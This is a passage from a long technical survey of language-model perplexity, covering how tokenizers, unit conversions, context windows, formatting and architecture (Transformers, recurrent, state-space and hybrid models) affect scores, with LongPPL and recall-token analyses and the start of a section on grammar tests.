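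Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, blame the way the models were trained. Ordinary training minimises the loss of a model whose weights will stay fixed, so it doesn't prepare the model to benefit from updates to its weights. They instead trained Transformers with 3 billion parameters to have a low loss after the updates. With attention limited to 8,000 tokens, these models reduced their loss with longer text as much as models with full attention did, up to 128,000 tokens. Because the method changes how the model is trained, it is no longer an addition to a finished model.

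## One text scored in words, subwords and bytes

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens, as well as on the model. Most current models use subwords, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones. Suppose two such models read the same text of 1,000 words and 6,000 bytes, and each has a total loss of 3,000 nats. They predict the text equally well, but their scores look very different:

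| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Loss per token | 2.31 nats | 1.76 nats |
| Perplexity per token | 10.05 | 5.84 |
| Perplexity per word | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Model B has the lower perplexity per token only because the same total loss is spread over more tokens. Many of the extra tokens are easy to predict, such as "olate" after "choc".

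### Converting between units

Two formulas remove the difference:

Perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens ÷ words)

Bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂(perplexity per token)

Model B's perplexity per word is 5.84^1.7, or 20.1, and its bits per byte are 1,700 ÷ 6,000 × 2.55, or 0.72. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (Bauwens, 2024) derives the same conversion for characters. Each character in plain English text takes one byte, but letters such as the Polish "ł" take two.

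The average number of bytes per token varies a lot with vocabulary size. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest among compact language models, gives about 2.4 for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. The contest's baseline model had the smaller vocabulary and scored 1.22 bits per byte, which is a perplexity of about 8 per token. A model with the same bits per byte and the larger vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 23 per token.

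Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, measured the effect on recent open models. They ran each model on WikiText-2 and then rescaled its perplexity to the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces. In two pairs of similar models, this reversed the order:

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Rescaled perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |
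| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |

Companies also change tokenizers between versions of a model. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.7, and estimates that the new tokenizer splits the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the old one. Willison measured a ratio of 1.46 on one text in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*.

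The conversions are exact if the loss and the counts come from the same text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trains models on Polish texts from before 1918. Its largest model had a loss of 2.6726 nats per token on 56,363,707 held-out tokens, which came from 189,138,427 bytes. That gives 1.149 bits per byte, whereas using the bytes per token of a smaller sample would have given 1.154. For several documents, the conversion divides the total loss by the total count of words or bytes.

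Another problem with perplexity per word is that people count words differently. WikiText treats a comma as a word, for example, but a program that splits text at spaces does not. Counting bytes avoids this problem. With either unit, it must also be possible to rebuild the whole text from the tokens.

### Several tokenisations of one text

Even an exact conversion slightly overstates the loss of a subword model. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" could be one token, or "ca" and "b", or "c" and "ab", or three single letters. The model's probability for the word is the sum of its probabilities for these sequences, but the usual score counts only the sequence that the tokenizer produces.

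The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can add them all up for a large neural network. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a survey of the subject, researchers have to approximate the sum or use a simpler model, such as an n-gram model. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, approximated it. They trained Transformers on English and German news, scored 128 tokenisations of each test document and combined the results into an estimate of the sum. To keep the scores comparable, they divided by the number of words:

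| Test text | Perplexity, usual tokenisation | Perplexity, estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 22.56 |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 179.20 | 175.87 |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 |

The gap was largest on the scientific abstracts, which were unlike the training text, but even there it was only 1.9 percent. It was small because the model depended heavily on the usual tokenisation. In the news test articles, the average loss on a word was 4.19 nats at its first occurrence, 2.59 when it was repeated and split into the same pieces, and 16.69 when it was repeated and split into different pieces. The alternative tokenisations therefore added very little probability.

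Cao and Rimell's method works with only one type of tokenizer. Chirkova and colleagues developed one that works with any tokenizer and applied it to GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. The gap was usually below 0.5 percent, but it reached 1.6 percent for GPT-2 on Twitter posts and 2.0 percent on transcribed speeches. These are percentages of the loss. Cao and Rimell's are percentages of perplexity, and their 1.9 percent is about 0.4 percent of the loss. The gap on the speeches was 0.02 bits per character. At six characters per word, that lowers perplexity per word by about 8 percent, enough to affect a comparison between two close models.

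### The unknown-word marker

Converting units does not make two scores comparable if the models predicted different texts. This happens when one model has a closed vocabulary, as those in the Penn Treebank contest did, and the other has an open one. The unknown-word marker makes up 4.8 percent of that corpus, so a model that always gave it a probability of 0.048 would lose 3 nats each time it appeared. An open-vocabulary model has to predict the actual word, and might lose 12 nats spelling out "typewriters". Over 1,000 words with 48 unknown ones, the difference is about 430 nats, which would raise a perplexity of 60 to 92 even if the models did equally well on the other 952 words.

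Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, write that replacing more words with the unknown-word marker "artificially improves the perplexity measure but produces a less useful model". A vocabulary containing only the marker gives a perplexity of 1 on any text. Sabrina Mielke returned to the problem in a 2019 blog post on comparing perplexity across tokenizers.

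A fair comparison can still include a closed-vocabulary model if the model's score also counts the bits needed to spell each unknown word. *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (Mielke and Eisner, 2018) builds a model along these lines from two recurrent networks, one that predicts the sequence of words and one that predicts the letters of a word. The method can extend any closed-vocabulary model. The published Penn Treebank scores leave out the bits for spelling, so nobody can convert them into bits per byte of the original newspaper text.

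### Context, start symbols and formatting

A model can use only a limited number of earlier tokens, so an evaluator has to decide how to split a longer text. GPT-2 Large, for example, has a window of 1,024 tokens. The quickest method is to cut the text into separate blocks of that length, but the model then predicts the beginning of every block with little or no context. The evaluator can instead overlap the windows and score only the new tokens in each. Hugging Face compared the two methods on WikiText-2 in *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 19.44 with separate blocks and 16.44 with windows that moved forward 512 tokens at a time.

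That is a 15 percent reduction with the same weights, text and tokenizer, as large as the reduction a Transformer got on WikiText-103 from kNN-LM and a cache together. Moving the window one token at a time would usually lower the score further, but it requires running the model separately for every token.

The first token of a text has no context. Some evaluation programs put a start symbol before the first token and score it, and others leave the first token out of the score. If the first token of a 20-token sentence has a loss of 10 nats and the others have a loss of 3 nats each, the perplexity is 28.5 with the first token and 20.1 without it. In a passage of 1,024 tokens, the same choice changes perplexity by less than 1 percent, so it matters mainly for test sets made of single sentences.

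Formatting also affects perplexity. WikiText has a space before every comma, and "5,000" appears in it as "5 @,@ 000", because its makers had already split the text into words. A model trained on ordinary web pages gives such strings a low probability. When OpenAI tested GPT-2 in 2019, it first undid this kind of formatting with reversible rules, which lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The rules lose no information, but scores obtained with and without them do not belong in the same ranking.

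### Comparing languages

Bits per character is a poor way to compare languages, because it depends on spelling. Cotterell and colleagues point to the Czech word "puč" and its German equivalent "Putsch". If a model assigns 12 bits to each word, the score is 4 bits per character in Czech and 2 in German.

They therefore used translations of the same speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages and divided the total bits in every language by the number of characters in the English version. They called this bits per English character. In each language they trained an LSTM that predicts single characters, so that no language could gain from an unknown-word marker. They also repeated the experiment after reducing every word to its dictionary form:

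| Language | Bits per character | Bits per English character | Bits per English character, dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Finnish | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Hungarian | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

French looks easier to predict than English when scored in bits per character, but English and Danish were the easiest of 21 languages when Cotterell and colleagues scored them in bits per English character. Scores tended to be worse in languages with more word endings, with a rank correlation of 0.59, but the correlation disappeared when they replaced words with their dictionary forms. They could not tell whether the endings carry extra information that no model could predict or whether the models failed to learn predictable endings.

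In a larger test, *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) compared 69 languages using translations of the Bible and did not reproduce the link with word endings. Simpler statistics of the text explained the differences better. The paper also addressed a worry about the parliamentary data, that translated text might be easier to predict than text originally written in the language, and found that it was not.

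Translations have another weakness, because there are many ways to say the same thing. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators. Small models trained on the parliamentary speeches were scored on each English sentence and its German versions. For 47 percent of the sentences, the English loss fell between the lowest and highest German losses, so which language had the lower loss depended on the translation chosen.

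Averages were steadier across the four complete German sets, which had losses between 6.43 and 6.64 nats per token, all below the English 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux could reverse the order only by collecting the hardest German version of every sentence into one set, which had a loss of 7.23. An ordinary test set would not be that skewed. But the losses are per token, and the two languages had separate tokenizers, so these results do not show that German is easier to predict than English.

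### Byte-level models and bits per byte

Some recent models have no subword tokenizer and predict one byte at a time, from 256 possible values. Their developers usually report bits per byte to allow comparison with subword models. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports bits per byte on 18,523 documents that the developers of OLMo 3, an open model, had held out for measuring perplexity.

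Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, quote eight works from 2020 to 2026 that use bits per byte as a fair measure across tokenizers, several of which call it independent of the tokenizer. Both researchers disagree, and their argument starts from untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such a model has a loss of log₂ of its vocabulary size on every token. With the vocabularies in *Parameter Golf*, that is 10 bits for every 2.4 bytes or 13 bits for every 3.7, so the untrained models score 4.2 and 3.5 bits per byte. An untrained byte-level model scores 8. The scores differ because the tokenizer has already learned which strings are common, and bits per byte counts this as part of the model's performance.

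Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the bits per byte of untrained models on English web text. They used byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a vocabulary, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens in English, 504 in Hindi and 117,000 in Russian. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third, which is a defect when comparing only the networks but not when measuring how well a tokenizer and a model compress text together.

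Training removes most of the subword model's head start. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte-level Transformer with 351 million parameters and a subword Transformer with 336 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Both saw the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Untrained, they would score 8 and about 3.8 bits per byte if they spread probability evenly. After training, they scored 0.963 and 0.916. The gap was 0.113 after 2 billion bytes and 0.048 at the end, when it was still shrinking slowly. The tokenizer may not be the only cause of the gap, since the two models also started from differently scaled embeddings, and Maliyawala and Lisal trained each model only once.

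The length of the context could reverse the result on computer code:

| How the code was scored | Byte-level model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes and same context, about 900 bytes | 0.656 | 0.600 |
| Windows of 2,048 bytes | 0.669 | 0.843 |

The subword model had trained on sequences of 512 tokens, which cover only about 900 bytes of code. A window of 2,048 bytes was far longer than that, so its loss rose by 40 percent. When each model had as much context as it had trained with, the byte-level model led by 0.024. Two of Maliyawala and Lisal's programs also contained simple errors. One left out the division by bytes and reported 3.20 bits per token as bits per byte. The other divided by slightly too few bytes, which raised the score from 0.977 to 0.979.

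The subword model had better bits per byte and also recalled facts better, answering 16.5 percent of 200 questions correctly against 7.0 percent for the byte-level model. The byte-level model did better at tasks such as counting and reversing letters after both had trained on examples of them (53.7 against 40.0 percent). Five of the ten comparisons showed no reliable difference.

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested many more tokenizers, using 85 versions of one 24-layer network trained on the same documents. For each of four benchmarks, they correlated the versions' bits per byte on the benchmark's text with their scores on it. If better prediction meant better answers, the correlations would be close to −1. They were −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test. Noise in the scores weakens any correlation, but the grammar test had the least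 noise and the weakest correlation.

Part of the explanation is that bits per byte includes loss that doesn't affect which answer the model picks. On a multiple-choice question, the loss on the correct option includes one part that depends on how likely the model is to produce any of the listed options, and another that depends on how likely it is to choose the correct one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second part. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that, in 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part.

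## Recurrent, state-space and Transformer models with similar scores

Two models with different architectures, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, can reach almost the same perplexity and still differ greatly in how well they recall something from earlier in a document. When Transformers overtook recurrent networks around 2019, the gaps in perplexity were large enough to make the comparison clear. Newer recurrent designs have since come close to Transformers in average perplexity, so researchers now also compare which tokens each kind of model predicts well.

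### Transformers overtake recurrent networks

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, compared their model with earlier results on WikiText-103. Leaving out models with a test-time cache, the main scores were:

| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | – | 48.7 |
| Gated convolutional network | – | 37.2 |
| QRNN, a faster variant of the LSTM | 151 million | 33.0 |
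| Transformer-XL, standard size | 151 million | 24.0 |
| Transformer with adaptive embeddings | 247 million | 20.5 |
| Transformer-XL, large | 257 million | 18.3 |

At 151 million parameters, the Transformer-XL's perplexity was 27 percent lower than the QRNN's, a difference of 0.32 nats. Dai and colleagues copied the QRNN's score from an earlier paper instead of retraining the model. In the 2017 re-test, tuning lowered the LSTM's Penn Treebank (PTB) score by 0.17 nats, so unequal tuning could explain part of the Transformer-XL's lead but probably not all of it.

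Earlier Transformers read text in separate blocks. The Transformer-XL stores every layer's states from the previous block and includes them in attention. Those states contain information from the block before that, so the span of text the model can use grows with the number of layers. With stored states, position numbers no longer give the word order, because the third token of the stored block and the third token of the current one would have the same number. Dai and colleagues solved this by encoding the distance between two tokens instead of their positions.

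Much of the improvement came from using longer context. With 128 million parameters, a plain Transformer that processed text in separate blocks had a perplexity of 31.2, not far below the QRNN's, while a Transformer-XL of the same size scored 26.8. Dai and colleagues estimated that the Transformer-XL benefited from up to 900 words of context, the QRNN from 500 and the LSTM from 400.

The Transformer-XL had almost no advantage on PTB, where it scored a perplexity of 54.5 and a retuned LSTM scored 55.3. That gap is smaller than the 1.0 difference that Melis and colleagues considered reliable on that corpus. On enwik8, which has about 20 times as much text, a Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters scored 1.06 bits per character, while the recurrent highway network had scored 1.27 with 46 million parameters.

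*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) lowered the WikiText-103 record to 17.1 by also keeping a compressed version of older states. Perplexity improved by 2.6 percent on frequent words and by about 20 percent on infrequent ones. The paper mentions a Transformer with 8 billion parameters that scored 10.7 after training on 170 gigabytes of other text. That text may have included the WikiText-103 test articles, so the paper compared only models trained on the WikiText-103 training text.

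### An LSTM with one attention head

In the same year, Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, argued that the field had abandoned LSTMs too quickly. Merity had led the work on the AWD-LSTM, and now added attention to a four-layer LSTM and trained it on enwik8:

| Model | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| LSTM, one attention head | 52 million | 1.076 |
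| LSTM, one attention head per layer | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers, 160 heads | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 88 million | 1.03 |
| Sparse Transformer, 30 layers | 95 million | 0.99 |

Transformers usually have several attention heads, or copies of the attention mechanism, in every layer. The LSTM with a single head scored within 2 percent of the smaller Transformer-XL. It trained for 25 passes over the text, each taking 30 minutes on one Titan V graphics processor, for a total of about 12 and a half hours. With a head in every layer, a pass took 67 minutes and the score barely improved.

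The table overstates the gain from attention because Merity chose the settings for the version with four heads and did not retune the others. A separately tuned LSTM without attention, by Melis and two colleagues, scored 1.195 bits per character with 48 million parameters. Merity's model with one head, which could attend to the previous 5,000 characters, still used about 10 percent fewer bits than that LSTM. The experiment shows that a recurrent network needs very little attention to compete with a Transformer, but it does not show that a recurrent network can compete without any attention.

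The paper originally also reported results on WikiText-103. Merity withdrew them because the conversion between scores from different tokenizers was wrong, so its case for the LSTM rests on enwik8.

### State-space models and Mamba

Attention stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. To predict the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with every key and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Storage grows with the length of the text, and total computation grows with the square of that length.

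A state-space model instead keeps a table of numbers whose size never changes. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the update in Mamba-2, a later version of the Mamba model, as:

New state = γ × old state + value × key

Output = new state × query

Here "value × key" is a table containing the product of each number in the value and each number in the key. The factor γ, which the layer calculates from the current token, controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, much like an LSTM's forget gate. Unlike an LSTM, these networks can process many tokens of a training text in parallel.

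Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a recurrent layer can need far less memory than an attention layer. One attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs 128 mebibytes to store 32,000 tokens, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent design, needs 1.05 mebibytes for a text of any length.

*Mamba* (2023) acknowledged that earlier state-space models had done worse on text than on other kinds of data, and proposed a "selective" version to match the modelling power of Transformers with computation that grows only in proportion to sequence length. Later experiments suggest that recurrent models can match Transformers on average loss. For example, *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examined a Transformer and a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on the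 same mixture of data. Their validation losses were roughly equal late in training.

### Five tokens in a thousand

Models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in ability. Suppose two models read a text of 1,000 tokens and assign the same probabilities to 995 of them. The other five are names and numbers that a reader could only know from earlier in the text. The first model gives each of these five a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.01.

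The second model's loss is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.01), or 4.5 nats, higher on each of the five tokens. The difference totals 22.5 nats, or 0.0225 nats per token averaged over the whole text, so the second model's perplexity is about 2.3 percent higher, for example 10.23 instead of 10. Zhao and colleagues' two baseline runs differed by 0.015 nats, so someone who sees only the averages could mistake most of this gap for noise. But if each model had to generate the five tokens by sampling, the first would get all five right 59 percent of the time and the second about once in 10 billion attempts.

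The two perplexities would be equal, hiding the failure completely, if the second model gave each of the other 995 tokens a probability 2.3 percent higher than the first model did, such as 0.2046 instead of 0.2. Without that increase, the failure would still be harder to see in a longer text. With the same five tokens in a text of 32,000, the gap in perplexity shrinks to 0.07 percent.

### The recall gap

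In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in real models. They trained 17 language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Some used attention, and others replaced it with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using filters that stay fixed after training.

To find the tokens that need recall, they looked for repeated pairs of tokens. If "Hakuna Matata" appears twice in a text, a model can predict the second "Matata" by looking back at the first. They counted the last token of such a pair as a recall token if the pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in training, since a model may simply have memorised a common pair like "of the". About 6.4 percent of the tokens met both conditions. The perplexities of four models of roughly similar size were:

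| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

Hyena's overall perplexity was only 5 percent higher than the attention model's, but its perplexity was more than twice as high on recall tokens and slightly lower on the others. Its loss was 0.84 nats higher on recall tokens, which made up 6.4 percent of the text. Averaged over all tokens, that is about 0.05 nats per token, about the size of the entire gap. Across all the gated-convolution models, recall tokens accounted for 82 percent of the gap on average.

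On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters scored 2.41, while a Hyena model 20 times its size still did worse, at 3.43.

The result surprised Arora and colleagues, because gated convolutions had passed artificial recall tests perfectly. Those tests required recalling one item per text, always at the same position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Predicting real text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances, and a filter that stays fixed after training cannot adjust to a new distance.

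Repeated pairs are a crude sign of recall, since they miss cases in which a writer refers back to something in different words. But a further experiment makes the explanation more convincing. Arora and colleagues modified fewer than 10 percent of a convolutional model's layers by adding an operation that works only on repeated pairs. This closed more than 80 percent of the recall gap, and the model's overall perplexity on the Pile fell below the Transformer's.

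### Copying with a fixed memory

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures in any model with a fixed-size state. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B values, and a model that has to repeat strings exactly needs a different state for each possible string, or it will confuse two of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a random token contains 16.6 bits, so the model can copy at most B ÷ 16.6 random tokens. Attention avoids this limit because its storage grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a Transformer with only two layers can copy strings of exponential length.

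In practice, models are often far from this storage limit. The 1.05 mebibytes in one Gated DeltaNet layer could in principle hold about 530,000 random tokens. Yet when Jelassi and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, Transformers were dramatically better than state-space models at copying text and retrieving information from it. Running out of bits is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the state-space models' weaker results.

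A recurrent layer also has to keep or discard information before it processes the tokens that might depend on it. If the decay factor γ stayed at 0.99, only 0.004 percent of an entry would be left after 1,000 tokens. If γ stayed at 1, entries would not decay, but every new token would add to the same table and interfere with the entries already there.

### Long contexts and the average token

Perplexity also barely reflects whether a Transformer can use distant context, even when the model stores every earlier token, because most tokens do not need that context. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied two Transformers that could read up to 8,000 tokens, one of which held the perplexity record on PG-19, a collection of books. Context beyond the latest 2,000 tokens improved predictions for only a small set of tokens, such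 as those the model could copy from far back, and it helped more on novels than on textbooks or magazines. It did not help at all on sentence-level prediction tasks.

Developers often used low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model understood them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested three models with long context windows on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. Their perplexity was inconsistent with their performance on most of the tasks. Llama 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had a comparable perplexity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) concludes that perplexity predicts performance well on short-text tasks but much less well on long-text tasks.

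*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) uses an arithmetic test to show that a model can still fail a task after its perplexity drops sharply. Position interpolation lets a Transformer read longer texts by squeezing their position numbers into the range it saw in training. At 16,384 tokens, four times the length Llama-2-7B trained on, interpolation lowered perplexity from over 100 to 15.4. But perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 a model would get by giving each of the ten digits equal probability.

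### LongPPL

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed keeping the formula for perplexity but changing which tokens it averages over. They started with LongEval, which tests whether a model can find a line in a long list and report the number stored there. Most of the answer is a fixed phrase that repeats the question, and only the number requires the list. As they varied the length of the list, perplexity on the number correlated closely with accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

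Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. It scores each token twice, once with the whole text so far and once with only the latest 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it passes two tests:

ln P(token given the whole text) − ln P(token given the latest 4,096 tokens) > 2

ln P(token given the whole text) > −2

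A token passes the first test if the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. It passes the second if its probability given the whole text is at least 0.135, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the whole text. For example, a report might name its auditor on page 2 and again on page 40. If the second mention has a probability of 0.6 with the whole report and 0.02 without the early pages, the difference in log-probability is 3.4 and the name is a key token. A random serial number whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 passes the first test but fails the second.

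On LongEval, the first test separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6 percent accuracy, and the two tests together did so with 98.2 percent. LongPPL is a model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. These tokens were selected with one strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, so every model under test was scored on the same tokens.

Fang and colleagues calculated both measures on 50 long government reports and compared them with scores on three benchmarks. LongBench contains realistic tasks such as summaries and questions about several documents, and RULER and LongEval mostly test retrieval. A correlation near −1 is best:

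| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The metric in the middle row uses every token but gives more weight to those that distant text helps predict. Its weak correlations show that the result depends on excluding the other tokens almost entirely. The choice of model to pick the tokens mattered less, since LongPPL still correlated strongly with LongBench when Mistral Large 2 or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B picked them.

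Key tokens are so rare that they have little effect on the ordinary average. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same thresholds to 10,000 government reports and found that 1.42 percent of tokens qualified. Raising a model's loss by one nat on every one of these tokens would raise its perplexity by only 1.4 percent. The number of key tokens per report ranged from 6 to 7,127, so a small sample of documents could give an unstable score.

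Fang and colleagues applied the same idea to training, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on long books with a loss that gives extra weight to tokens that benefit from distant text. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46 percent, against 24 percent with the ordinary loss, and the RULER score was 49.7, against 42.7. The gain on LongBench was only 1.3 points. With scientific papers as training text, LongEval accuracy improved by 2 points.

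*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL, a specialised measure, on short texts to compare different ways of writing out reasoning steps. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82.

Fang and colleagues argued that perplexity fails on long texts because of a poor choice of tokens, not a flaw in the logarithmic score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) likewise identifies averaging as a problem, and proves that a model can make a confident mistake on a text while its average loss gets arbitrarily close to zero. But it argues that the score is also flawed, because perplexity tends to favour less confident models, especially on long texts, and choosing better tokens would not correct this bias.

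### Hybrids compared on loss and tasks

Many recent models are hybrids, with a few attention layers for recall. The largest controlled comparison is *Olmo Hybrid*. Olmo 3 is a 7-billion-parameter Transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Three quarters of its layers can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept the parameter count and training recipe nearly the same, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens.

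The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens to reach the Transformer's loss on web text. It needed 49 percent fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Its scores on other tasks were less uniform:

| Tasks | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
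| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, the hybrid had the lower loss but was worse at programming and general questions. Mid-training, a shorter second stage on selected text, removed both deficits. However, the two models' mid-training differed. The hybrid's used twice the batch size, a data mixture from a larger Olmo model and a final step that merged two separate runs, so the scores after pretraining are the fairer comparison of the architectures.

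In smaller experiments, models with lower loss mostly had higher accuracy. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) trained models with 100 and 230 million parameters, and a hybrid of attention and state-space layers had both the lowest training loss and the highest average accuracy at each size. Its accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the Transformer's at the smaller size but only 0.3 points higher at the larger. Adding the same state-space layers to a purely recurrent model lowered its loss at both sizes, but at 100 million parameters its accuracy stayed at 39.6 percent.

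To find where the 1-billion-parameter models that tied on overall loss differed, Li and Merrill separately scored the tokens that completed a run of five tokens already seen in the text. The purely recurrent model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than the Transformer on these. It was better than the Transformer on nouns, verbs and other words with many possible alternatives, once they excluded words the model could copy. A hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers was best on those words and kept up with the Transformer on the repeated runs.

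Li and Merrill found a similar division between the finished 7-billion-parameter models. Olmo Hybrid's loss was lower than Olmo 3's by 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words such as "of" and "which", but the difference almost disappeared on long repeated passages. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at keeping track of which person had which attribute, and the Transformer was better at predicting the bracket that closes an earlier one. They recommend reporting the loss on copied and non-copied tokens alongside the overall loss, which takes almost no extra computation because the evaluation already computes a loss for every token.

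The explanations conflict for long texts. After further training on long documents with the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, although Olmo 3 led by 3 points at 4,000 tokens. Merrill and colleagues attribute the hybrid's lead to its recurrent layers, but Qiao and colleagues have evidence against that explanation. They trained a Transformer and six hybrids, in which half of the layers used full attention and the other half used either a recurrent design or attention limited to a window. All seven had almost identical validation loss. Their LongPPL scores differed clearly early in training, but the gaps shrank as training continued.

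Qiao and colleagues then restricted one kind of layer at a time in the trained hybrids to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers made LongPPL much worse in every hybrid, while restricting the others, including the recurrent ones, changed it very little. Hybrids with large attention windows took longest to learn long-range recall. Qiao and colleagues think this is because a model that can predict most tokens from a large window gains little from learning to use earlier ones. Olmo 3 has such windows and Olmo Hybrid does not, so some of the hybrid's gain on RULER may come from removing them. But the models in the restriction test had only about 100 million parameters, and recurrent layers may store more in a model 70 times as large.

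## Grammar tests and human reading times

An average over all tokens can hide weak grammar as well as weak recall, because a rule such as subject-verb agreement determines only a few words in each paragraph. Linguists therefore test grammar separately, and some have compared the results with perplexity. Psychologists have compared models' word probabilities with the time people take to read each word. In some of these studies, models with lower perplexity did better, but in others they did no better or even worse.

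### How a grammar test works

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must be "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that relies on neighbouring words will tend to prefer "is". A researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares its probabilities for the two verbs. The model passes the test if "are" is more probable, for example 0.03 against 0.01 for "is".

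The test checks only whether the model gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. If "are" is correct, a model that gives "are" 0.003 and "is" 0.001 passes, while a model that gives "are" 0.03 and "is" 0.04 fails, although the first model's loss on the word is 2.3 nats higher.

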